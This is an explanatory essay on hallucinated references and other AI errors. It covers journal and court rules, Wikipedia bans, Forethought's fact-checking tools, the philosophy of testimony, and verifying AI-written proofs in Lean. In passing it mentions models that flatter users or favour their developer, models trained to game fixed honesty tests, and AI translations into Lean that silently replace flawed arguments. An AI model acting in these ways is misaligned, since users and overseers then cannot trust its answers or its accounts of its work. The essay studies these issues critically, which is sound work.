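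Journals vary widely in how quickly they correct fake references after publication. The dental journal that cited a non-existent paper attributed to Guillaume Cabanac corrected the reference about two months after he reported it. A Springer Nature journal published a paper in November 2025 that credits a co-founder of Retraction Watch with a *Nature* article that does not exist. The journal had still not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

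### Should one invented reference sink a paper?

Springer Nature withdraws any submission found to contain hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. The political science editor Alison Johnston bars authors from resubmitting such work to her journal. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS board seemed unsure what to do about its 53 affected papers, and asks what a single invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper.

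Dietterich answers that "we can't trust anything in the paper". How strongly an invented reference supports this conclusion depends on how much more often careless authors submit them than careful ones do. If 20% of authors never check AI output, and 10% of their papers contain an invented reference compared with 0.5% of everyone else's, then 1,000 papers would include 20 by careless authors and 4 by careful ones with invented references. A paper with an invented reference would therefore have an 83% chance of coming from a careless author. If careless authors then started running a free reference checker, and only 1% of their papers still contained invented references, that chance would drop to 33%. The rule would make bibliographies cleaner, but it would become a worse way to find papers with unchecked claims.

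ACL gives a separate reason for strictness, which is that invented references spread to other papers and make non-existent works look real, even if the rest of the paper citing them is sound.

The main argument for leniency is that an honest author can make this mistake without affecting the findings. The dental paper's false reference, for example, had no bearing on its conclusions, according to a co-author. Mohammad Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik would classify invented references as misconduct when the references serve as data, as they do in a literature review. Hosseini still wants a public correction in every other case.

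A strict rule also punishes the fault that is easiest to prove, rather than the most harmful. An invented reference in an introduction can lead to a ban, while a real trial cited for the opposite of its result usually goes unnoticed. Rejecting a submission is proportionate to one confirmed fabrication, because the researchers can correct the paper and submit it elsewhere. A year's ban for every co-author is harder to justify unless there are other signs that nobody checked the paper.

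In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis (2026) first proposes that authors embed in each paper the official record for every cited work with a DOI, taken from the agency that registered it. The conference's software would fetch the same record and compare the fields, so an invented record would fail immediately. A second check would compare the visible reference with the embedded record, in case a model had copied the record correctly but garbled the visible text. People would need to look up only the references without a DOI.

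Spinellis then questions whether references are worth checking. Long reference lists used to show that an author had studied the field, because compiling them took effort. A chatbot can now produce one in seconds, so checking that the entries exist only keeps up the appearance of scholarship. He proposes that conferences require only the references a paper needs, and replace most "related work" sections with an archived AI-assisted search that includes the queries, the papers found and the analysis. He notes that Einstein's paper on special relativity cites nothing, as evidence that good science doesn't need long lists.

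The technical part is cheap and would catch most chimeric references, but it does not help with court cases or web pages. The archived search is a weaker idea. Einstein had far less literature to cover than a researcher does today, and a record of a search does not show that anyone read the results. The search would also need checking, because AI systems often overstate what earlier papers have answered, as they did in Zyskind's test.

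### Courts

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covers invented cases in US federal courts. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* imposed a $5,000 penalty under this rule. Some courts and judges have added requirements specifically about AI.

| Court | Requirement |
|---|---|
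| Judge Brantley Starr, federal court in northern Texas (2023) | Lawyers certify either that they used no generative AI or that a person will check its text against print sources or traditional legal databases |
| Federal Court of Canada (2023, updated 2024) | A document with AI-generated content must declare this in its first paragraph |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia (2025) | Authors who used AI for written submissions verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, and may not rely on AI alone to do so |

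A disclosure shows a judge which filings to check more closely, but a lawyer can truthfully disclose the use of AI and still cite an invented case. The New South Wales rule is more useful because it specifies the facts that the author must verify. It also requires more than a check by a second AI tool, which reduces the risk of missing errors that models share.

Opponents of special rules argue that lawyers already have a duty to check what they file, whatever software they use. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate similar to Starr's and dropped the idea in 2024 after receiving mostly critical comments.

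Certificates will do little to help people who represent themselves and don't know that chatbots invent cases, and these people account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database. Courts could help them by checking citations when a filing arrives. The nonprofit behind CourtListener already offers a free lookup tool, though a clerk would have to treat any case the tool can't find as unverified.

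### Wikipedia

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned using language models to generate or rewrite article text. They made two exceptions. Editors may use a model for basic copy-edits to their own writing, as long as it adds no content, and to translate articles from other language editions, if they know both languages well enough to catch mistakes.

A separate rule from August 2025 lets administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it was clearly generated by a model and nobody reviewed it. The accepted signs include remarks addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that do not exist. Writing style alone does not justify sanctions against an editor, since some people write like chatbots. These rules cover only the English edition, and volunteers do the checking.

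### Forethought's five proposals

The rules so far apply to people who write particular kinds of text. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes shared tools that would help people judge almost any text.

**Notes on any web page.** This would extend X's Community Notes to the whole internet. AI systems would write notes on misleading content, as they already do on X. A classifier would predict whether readers with different views would find a note helpful, so that it could appear before many people had rated it. Forethought estimates a cost of 1 to 10 cents for a tweet-length post, which is trivial if thousands of people read the post. Other sites would have to agree to show the notes, or readers would have to install a browser extension. The system would favour notes that people agree on, so a true but unpopular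 correction might never appear.

**Flagging misrepresented sources.** A program would split a text into claims, fetch the relevant passages from the cited works, and underline misrepresented sources, selective quotations and emotive language. Writers could run it before publishing, like a spellchecker. Forethought suggests starting with a button that checks whether an author has described a paper accurately, and the planned ScholarOne feature would do something similar for editors.

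Checking everything a person reads could be expensive. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences an hour. With five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, checking them would take 3 million tokens, which Forethought estimates would cost from $1 to hundreds of dollars. The reader would also see about 30 false alarms an hour if the program wrongly flagged 5% of sound sentences.

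A reliability-tracking program would collect a public figure's past statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the claims with primary sources, check whether the predictions came true and whether the person kept the promises, and rate each category separately. According to Forethought, early prototypes exist, and assessing one person could cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

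People could game the ratings by making only safe statements or deleting embarrassing ones, so Forethought would also track who says interesting things and who deletes posts. For disputed topics, it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. That avoids a single judge of truth, but supporters of rival politicians could each see a good rating for their own side. People with low ratings might sue, which Forethought hopes to make less likely by publishing the method. Small samples would also make the ratings imprecise. If 35 of 50 sampled predictions came true, the person's real success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

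**Tests of models' honesty** would cover more than factual accuracy. One test swaps the company or political party in an otherwise identical question to see whether the model favours its own developer or one side. Another changes the user's apparent opinion to see whether the model flatters people. A third lists every claim a careful reader could find in a model's answer and penalises statements that could be read as false.

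Forethought would also test whether a model's stated confidence is honest, using a scoring rule under which exaggeration worsens the average score. One such rule sets a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if it says 70%, and 0.30 if it says 100%. Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience already penalise wrong answers but do not test for flattery or bias. Developers could train their models to pass any fixed test, so Forethought recommends changing the tests from time to time.

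**Provenance tracing** would let a reader follow the full chain of citations from any claim back to the original data, with a reliability score for each link. Software would split documents into individual claims, follow their references, infer missing links where it could, and look for sources that cite each other in a circle. For bixonimania, the chain would have led from the *Cureus* article to a preprint described in its own text as made up.

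Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but mistakes accumulate along a chain. Software that identifies each link correctly 90% of the time gets all four links in a chain right only 66% of the time. The system is also hard to start because it becomes useful only when it covers a large share of what people read, so Forethought suggests beginning with one collection, such as arXiv or Wikipedia. Chatbot claims that name no source would receive little trust, which would give developers a reason to provide sources.

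### A full epistemic stack

A related plan, for what its proponents call a full epistemic stack, divides the work into layers. This is meant to keep the decision about who assigns the reliability scores out of the shared system.

| Layer | What it stores or does |
|---|---|
| Observations | Original data and testimony, with a record of who produced them and when |
| Inference | Links from each claim to the evidence and reasoning behind it |
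| Discourse | Counterarguments, competing explanations and later corrections |
| Assessment | Judgements about which claims and sources to trust |

The first three layers would be public records in a common format. Each app that used them would make its own assessments, so a medical search tool could apply stricter standards than a news app. People who disagree about a drug could still share one record of which trials tested it and what critics have written about those trials. Whenever someone traced a claim to its source, the result would go into the shared record, so nobody would have to repeat the search.

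Parts of this system already exist, such as nanopublications, which are single scientific statements published in a machine-readable form with their origin attached. Getting people to use the system is the hard part, and several earlier projects of this kind achieved few of their aims. The proponents expect chatbots and search tools to consult the records far more often than people do.

Leaving trust to the apps also leaves some room for manipulation. A company could add only the trials that favour its drug, and every app would then work from a biased record. One remedy is to let anyone challenge or add to a record, but somebody then has to filter out bad-faith challenges. Another is to have several institutions maintain separate collections, as public libraries do.

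### If the tools become easy to build

Forethought's later essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that building such tools may soon stop being the main difficulty. Two years before the essay, language models were not good enough. When it was written, they were good enough for many useful tools, but few people had worked on developing them. As AI takes over more of the research and programming, anyone with enough computing power could have strong versions built quickly.

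Forethought expects three obstacles to remain. Computing power costs money, so rich organisations will have an advantage. People have to adopt the tools and trust the right ones. Developers also need a way to measure whether a tool leads people to the truth. This is fairly easy for forecasts, which eventually turn out right or wrong, but much harder for conceptual arguments, where training that rewards answers people find helpful could produce a tool that is persuasive instead of correct.

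The greatest worry in the essay about tools for tracking misinformation is "trust lock-in". People trust a tool because others use it, and use it because they trust it, so a mediocre or biased tool that arrives early could be hard to replace. It could also recommend itself over its rivals. Automation may increase this risk. Good fact-checking tools now require editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Automated tools would depend more on computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy.

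Forethought recommends making the tools open to inspection and getting good ones into use early. It accepts that early adoption could lock in a bad tool, but argues that some tool will be first anyway. It also suggests that organisations without large budgets could evaluate other people's tools and publish the results, which may cost less than building their own. They would still need people to label new claims, and Forethought expects human judgement to become relatively more expensive as the rest of the work is automated.

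## Whether trust in AI-produced knowledge requires automated checking

People accept most of what they learn from others without checking it, so it is not obvious that AI-written text needs different treatment. The argument that it does, and that software must do the checking, runs as follows:

1. Fluent text is no evidence of truth.
2. Errors sit among correct statements, and nothing marks them out.
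3. AI systems produce more text than people can check.
4. It is reasonable to trust a text only if readers know its error rate and the rate is low enough for their purpose.
5. Therefore, software must do the checking.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Premises 1 to 4 show that somebody must find out the error rate, and hand-checking a random sample can do that. Automation becomes necessary only if the rate is too high for the intended use and there are too many claims to check by hand.

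### Fluent text and truth

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus explains that someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language of a subject together with its content. A language model picks up the style of experts even where it has not learned the facts, so its style doesn't show that it knows the subject.

Fluency is some evidence that the broad outline of an answer is right, but very little evidence about the details. A model that can discuss bankruptcy law in the right terms will probably get the outline right, and its mistakes will mostly be in details such as dates and section numbers. The tests at PwC are consistent with this, since most of the cited pages were on topic but many did not support the specific facts. The argument depends only on fluency being weak evidence about details.

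The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a more radical claim in 2024, that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the sense defined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt, as quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may even say true things. In the abstract given in beSpacific's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks and colleagues call the models "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which involves only indifference to truth, and argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

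Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies to agents, which language models are not. It argues that the real danger is systems that simulate expertise without logical grounding.

A more useful objection for readers is that indifference to truth does not settle how reliable a source is. A thermometer has no concern for truth, yet people rightly rely on it. In May 2026, an AI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?* interprets the result as "truth-blind generation" but accepts the proof because nine mathematicians checked it. If Hicks and colleagues are right, readers lose one ordinary reason for believing a speaker, sincerity, but they can still have others.

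### Finding the errors

Errors in AI-written text are more common on obscure topics, towards the end of long texts and next to other errors. A reader who knows this can catch more of them by checking the riskiest sentences first, but the unchecked sentences still contain errors that look like the text around them.

Another common strategy, which Magnus calls calibration, is to test a source on what one already knows and trust it on the rest if it passes. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if a person's knowledge ran out exactly where one's own does.

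Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. When asked directly, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When Magnus first asked about a related and much-discussed argument, it could answer well, and it then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. One answer wrongly credited the thesis to James, Popper and Lewis, even though Rudner and Douglas are in its name.

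Newer models make fewer mistakes, but testing a model on facts the reader already knows will still make it look more reliable than it is on unfamiliar ones. Models and readers both learn mostly from well-documented material, so they tend to know little about the same subjects.

If a deep research agent writes a report with 113 links, a person spending five minutes on each would need almost nine and a half hours to confirm that every source supports its sentence. That number of links is realistic, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent averaged 111 supported citations per report on DeepResearch Bench.

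A reader could instead check a random sample of 30 links, which would take two and a half hours. If all 30 are sound, the reader can be 95% confident that at most nine of the 113 are bad. That may be enough for an overview of a topic, but not if one bad link could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The reader also would not know which of the unchecked links might be bad.

Liability could make authors do the checking. This is fairer and less wasteful than leaving the work to thousands of readers, but checking by hand would still take nine and a half hours. An author who fears a penalty can spend the time, cite fewer sources or run an automated checker. Many will run the checker, so liability would do more to create demand for automated checks than to replace them.

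Some output needs no separate check because using it exposes the errors. Someone who follows a chatbot's instructions for a camera soon notices if a menu does not exist. Programmers run their code, usually with automatic tests, though these cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes a stricter check. A general-purpose AI model rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The rewritten code passed the test suite, and the model then proved it correct for every possible input.

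Using a claim is a good way to test it only when failures happen quickly, are easy to see and do little harm. A wrong date in a history essay causes no failure, and a wrong drug dose shows up by harming a patient. Software tests and proofs are themselves automated checks, so code supports the case for automated checking more than it weakens it.

### What entitles a hearer to believe a speaker

Premise 4 seems too strict for everyday life. Nobody knows a colleague's error rate or verifies everything a colleague mentions over lunch. Some regular users treat a model much like a colleague, though a somewhat less trustworthy one.

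Philosophers have long asked what justifies trust in other people's reports. David Hume wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from such reports (quoted in *Testimony*, Gelfert 2018). Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing a report. The table applies three positions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* to language models.

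| Position | What the hearer needs | What this means for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism, which goes back to Hume | Experience that people's reports are generally true | Experience with people does not carry over, so users need separate evidence about models |
| Local reductionism (Elizabeth Fricker) | Reasons to think this speaker is reliable on this occasion | Users need evidence about this model on this kind of question |
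| Non-reductionism (C. A. J. Coady, following Thomas Reid) | No good reason to doubt the report | Users may believe the model unless they know of a reason not to, such as a high error rate |

Coady argues against Hume that people cannot confirm for themselves that testimony is generally reliable, because they have checked too few facts and most of their checks consist of asking someone else. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* explains that Coady therefore treats testimony as a basic source of knowledge, much like perception and memory. Fricker also argues against Hume that testimony is too varied to have one level of reliability, since friends are better informed about their own taste in music than about politics. AI models also lack a single level of reliability, since their error rates differ enormously between well-documented and obscure topics.

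Fricker's position has difficulties too. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to believe the answer, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. Non-reductionists can explain this easily, but critics say they permit gullibility. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt or believe the report, and accepting it seems irrational.

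A model's text is more like the notebook than the stranger's directions. Reid argued that we have a right to believe what people tell us because they are naturally disposed to tell the truth and can, to some extent, sense when others are not doing so. A model has no such natural disposition, and its fluent style makes it much harder for readers to sense when it is unreliable. Even someone who accepts Coady's view about people therefore has reason to ask for evidence that a model is reliable. Models' known failure rates also give readers a reason to doubt them, at least on hard questions.

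Magnus doubts that models can testify, because testimony requires competence and sincerity, and a model does not have beliefs in the usual sense. Löschke's *Credible LLMs* proposes judging models by credibility instead of trustworthiness. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, recommends treating AI as if it were a human testifier where that helps answer questions about its role. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes models as agents that pursue knowledge and shape what people believe. Users need evidence about a model's errors whichever description they prefer, because none of them makes the model reliable.

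A person or company can partly make up for a model's lack of sincerity by vouching for its output. An OpenAI spokesperson did this for some of the company's mathematical results, telling Scientific American (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026) that "we take responsibility for the correctness of these results". Such a promise gives the company something to lose if the results are wrong, but its reliability depends on how well the results were checked.

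A model's track record is in some ways worse evidence of reliability than a colleague's. Colleagues more often admit that they don't know, and their habits change slowly. Developers can alter a model between one conversation and the next, and a small change in the question can change the answer. In another respect, the evidence about models is much better, because tests like AA-Omniscience ask them thousands of questions, and nobody has tested a colleague that way. But a model's error rate on those questions is a poor guide to its error rate on others.

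A track record can justify trusting a model without checking each claim, provided that it covers the same version of the model and the same kind of question. This weakens premise 4 without refuting it. Readers need only a rough idea of the error rate, and a good record gives them that.

A question in the forum thread *When is it acceptable to cite an LLM?* suggests a way to avoid the problem. If a model names a source for a claim, a writer should cite the source if it is sound, and if it is unsound, the claim has no support, so the model's word adds nothing in either case. This is good advice for anyone writing for publication, and it treats the model as a search tool instead of as evidence. But somebody still has to open the source, which raises the problem of the nine and a half hours again.

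Falling error rates are a more serious challenge, because they could make checking unnecessary. Suppose a claim has probability p of being false, relying on it if it is false would cost H, and a checker with recall r costs c per claim. If we ignore false alarms, checking is worthwhile when

p × r × H > c

DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim and catches about 76% of errors. If 10% of claims are false, it is worth using wherever a false claim would cost more than about $15. If 1% are false, the threshold rises to about $150. Fewer uses therefore need a check as models improve, and many everyday questions already don't need one.

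Somebody has to establish that a model's error rate is low, and this gets harder as models improve. Showing by hand that fewer than one claim in 1,000 is false requires checking about 3,000 claims and finding no errors, which takes about 250 hours at five minutes per claim. A lower error rate also may not reduce the total number of errors. If models make a tenth as many errors per page but people use them to write ten times as many pages, the total stays the same.

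### Whether an AI checker only moves the problem

A checker built on a language model can also be wrong, so it might seem to need its own checker. Coady's objection to Hume has the same form. I ask Bill to confirm what Alice said, then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable. The checks either go on forever or lead back to Alice.

The chain of checks ends when someone looks at the evidence directly, for instance by comparing a sample of the checker's verdicts with the original documents. After that, an imperfect checker can be useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false. At the rates measured on research reports, DeepFact-Eval would pass about 24 false claims and 792 true ones, so about 3% of the claims it passed would be false, compared with 10% of the original set. It would also flag 108 true claims. The improvement will be smaller if the checker makes the same errors as the model that wrote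 the claims.

### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematicians also depend on more results than they can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and describes how the proof assistant Lean reduces it. Checking a proof in Lean takes three steps.

1. A person or an AI model writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof in the same language.
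3. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem according to fixed logical rules.

Lecture notes from MIT describe everything except the kernel, including AI-written code, as "untrusted search". A wrong step fails whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or an AI model. Until recently, translating a research paper into Lean took too much work for most mathematicians. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), anyone with a subscription to a frontier AI model can now do it.

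In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

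A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean makes papers more reliable, even though its kernel catches mistakes like sign errors. The withdrawals came from a single error, and 55% of the papers had no code, so an error in a paper chosen at random would be in one without code more than half of the time.

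Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog about Lean, recommends asking four questions before relying on such code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them roughly as follows:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second, independent kernel accept it?

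Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim is the hardest part to automate. The Xena guide gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. The faulty version refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, so it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the faulty version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

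The opposite mistake, a formal statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim, is more dangerous because the proof goes through and the paper appears to have passed. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. The claimed result in one paper is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

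Reading the statement of a formally proved theorem can take a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the guide's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeds, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

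Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the guide's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. The question about axioms matters because a proof can assume what it is supposed to establish. Adam Mickiewicz University's course page *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to list the axioms to tell a real proof from a conditional one.

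The need for a second kernel became clear in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. An unrelated bug caused a week-old version of the main independent kernel to accept the proof too. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. Lean FRO promises in *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) to invest in more independent kernels.

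Such bugs are rare compared with mismatches between code and prose. The website Artificial Wasteland asked the four questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers.

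Even when a formal statement and its formal proof are correct, the proof written in ordinary language may be wrong. An AI model that translates a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace it, and Lean will accept the result. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up does not correspond to the written version. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument or build on it cannot rely on the Lean check.

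Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often translations of real papers fail. Their examples of real mistranslations are better evidence for that.

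*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large formalisation effort but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. One obvious risk is that a subtly wrong definition gets into a shared library and thousands of later proofs build on it.

### Why most facts have no proof checker

A proof checker works because the files it is given contain everything needed to check the theorem. The definitions fix what the statement means, and the axioms and rules fix what counts as a proof. But whether coffee is native to Africa depends on facts about plants, which software can check only against documents that may be wrong, out of date or copied from one another. Writing the claim in a formal language would not help, because someone would still have to supply the botanical facts as assumptions.

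Software can check small parts of a factual text almost decisively. It can confirm that a quotation matches a document word for word, that a sum is right, or that an identifier belongs to the cited title. These checks compare one text with another or carry out a calculation, so they cannot determine whether a study's evidence is good enough for its conclusion.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking a scientific claim by strength. Formal proof is at the top, followed by code execution and physical measurement. Human judgement, weak signals and a model's own opinion are at the bottom. According to the survey, the work on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

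Ding and colleagues then examined 24 systems that carry out research, mostly in computing and AI, to see what a reviewer could inspect. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new. Ding and colleagues call this the "verification gap". Nine systems ran in a closed loop, using their results to decide what to do next without a person. Only one of the nine had outside validation within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

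The sample is small, and the two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files. A missing log prevents readers from finding out how many attempts came before the published one, though it does not make the result wrong. If a system runs 20 experiments on a treatment that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A fact-checker that compared the paper with only the log of the successful run would find no error.

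Reporting only successful attempts does no harm in mathematics. A proof that a model finds on its thousandth attempt is as valid as one it finds on its first, so OpenAI's success on fewer than one problem in ten is no reason to doubt the proofs. In experimental science, however, failed attempts are part of the evidence, so automated checking of AI-run experiments requires records of them, which most of the surveyed systems do not release.

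### Strong and weak versions of the thesis

The claim that trust requires automated checking can mean several things, and the arguments do not support them equally.

| Thesis | Do the arguments support it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody should trust an AI-written claim unless software has checked it | No. A good track record, a test through use or a human check can be enough |
| People who rely on large amounts of AI-written text need automated checks if errors are costly | Yes, as long as error rates are too high for the purpose and people cannot check every claim |
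| Developers and publishers should run any check that is cheap and nearly decisive | Yes, even if premise 4 is false |
| Text that has passed automated checks deserves trust | No. The checker may miss errors, and passing one check proves nothing about the others |

The strong thesis, that trust always requires automated checking, fails even in mathematics, where such checking works best. Nine mathematicians verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which gave everyone else a good reason to accept it. They could do this because there was only one proof to read. Experts don't have time to check 722 manuscripts at once, so the thesis that large amounts of text require automated checking applies there.

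That thesis also depends on prices and error rates, so the uses it applies to will change. A hospital that summarises thousands of patient records a day needs automated checks now, because a missed allergy can kill and nobody has time to reread every record, whereas a student who asks for the capital of Peru doesn't need them. For uses in between, such as literature reviews and news summaries, the need depends on how often the model is wrong on that kind of question. Someone has to measure that before deciding, and the measurement has to include claims that a person has checked.
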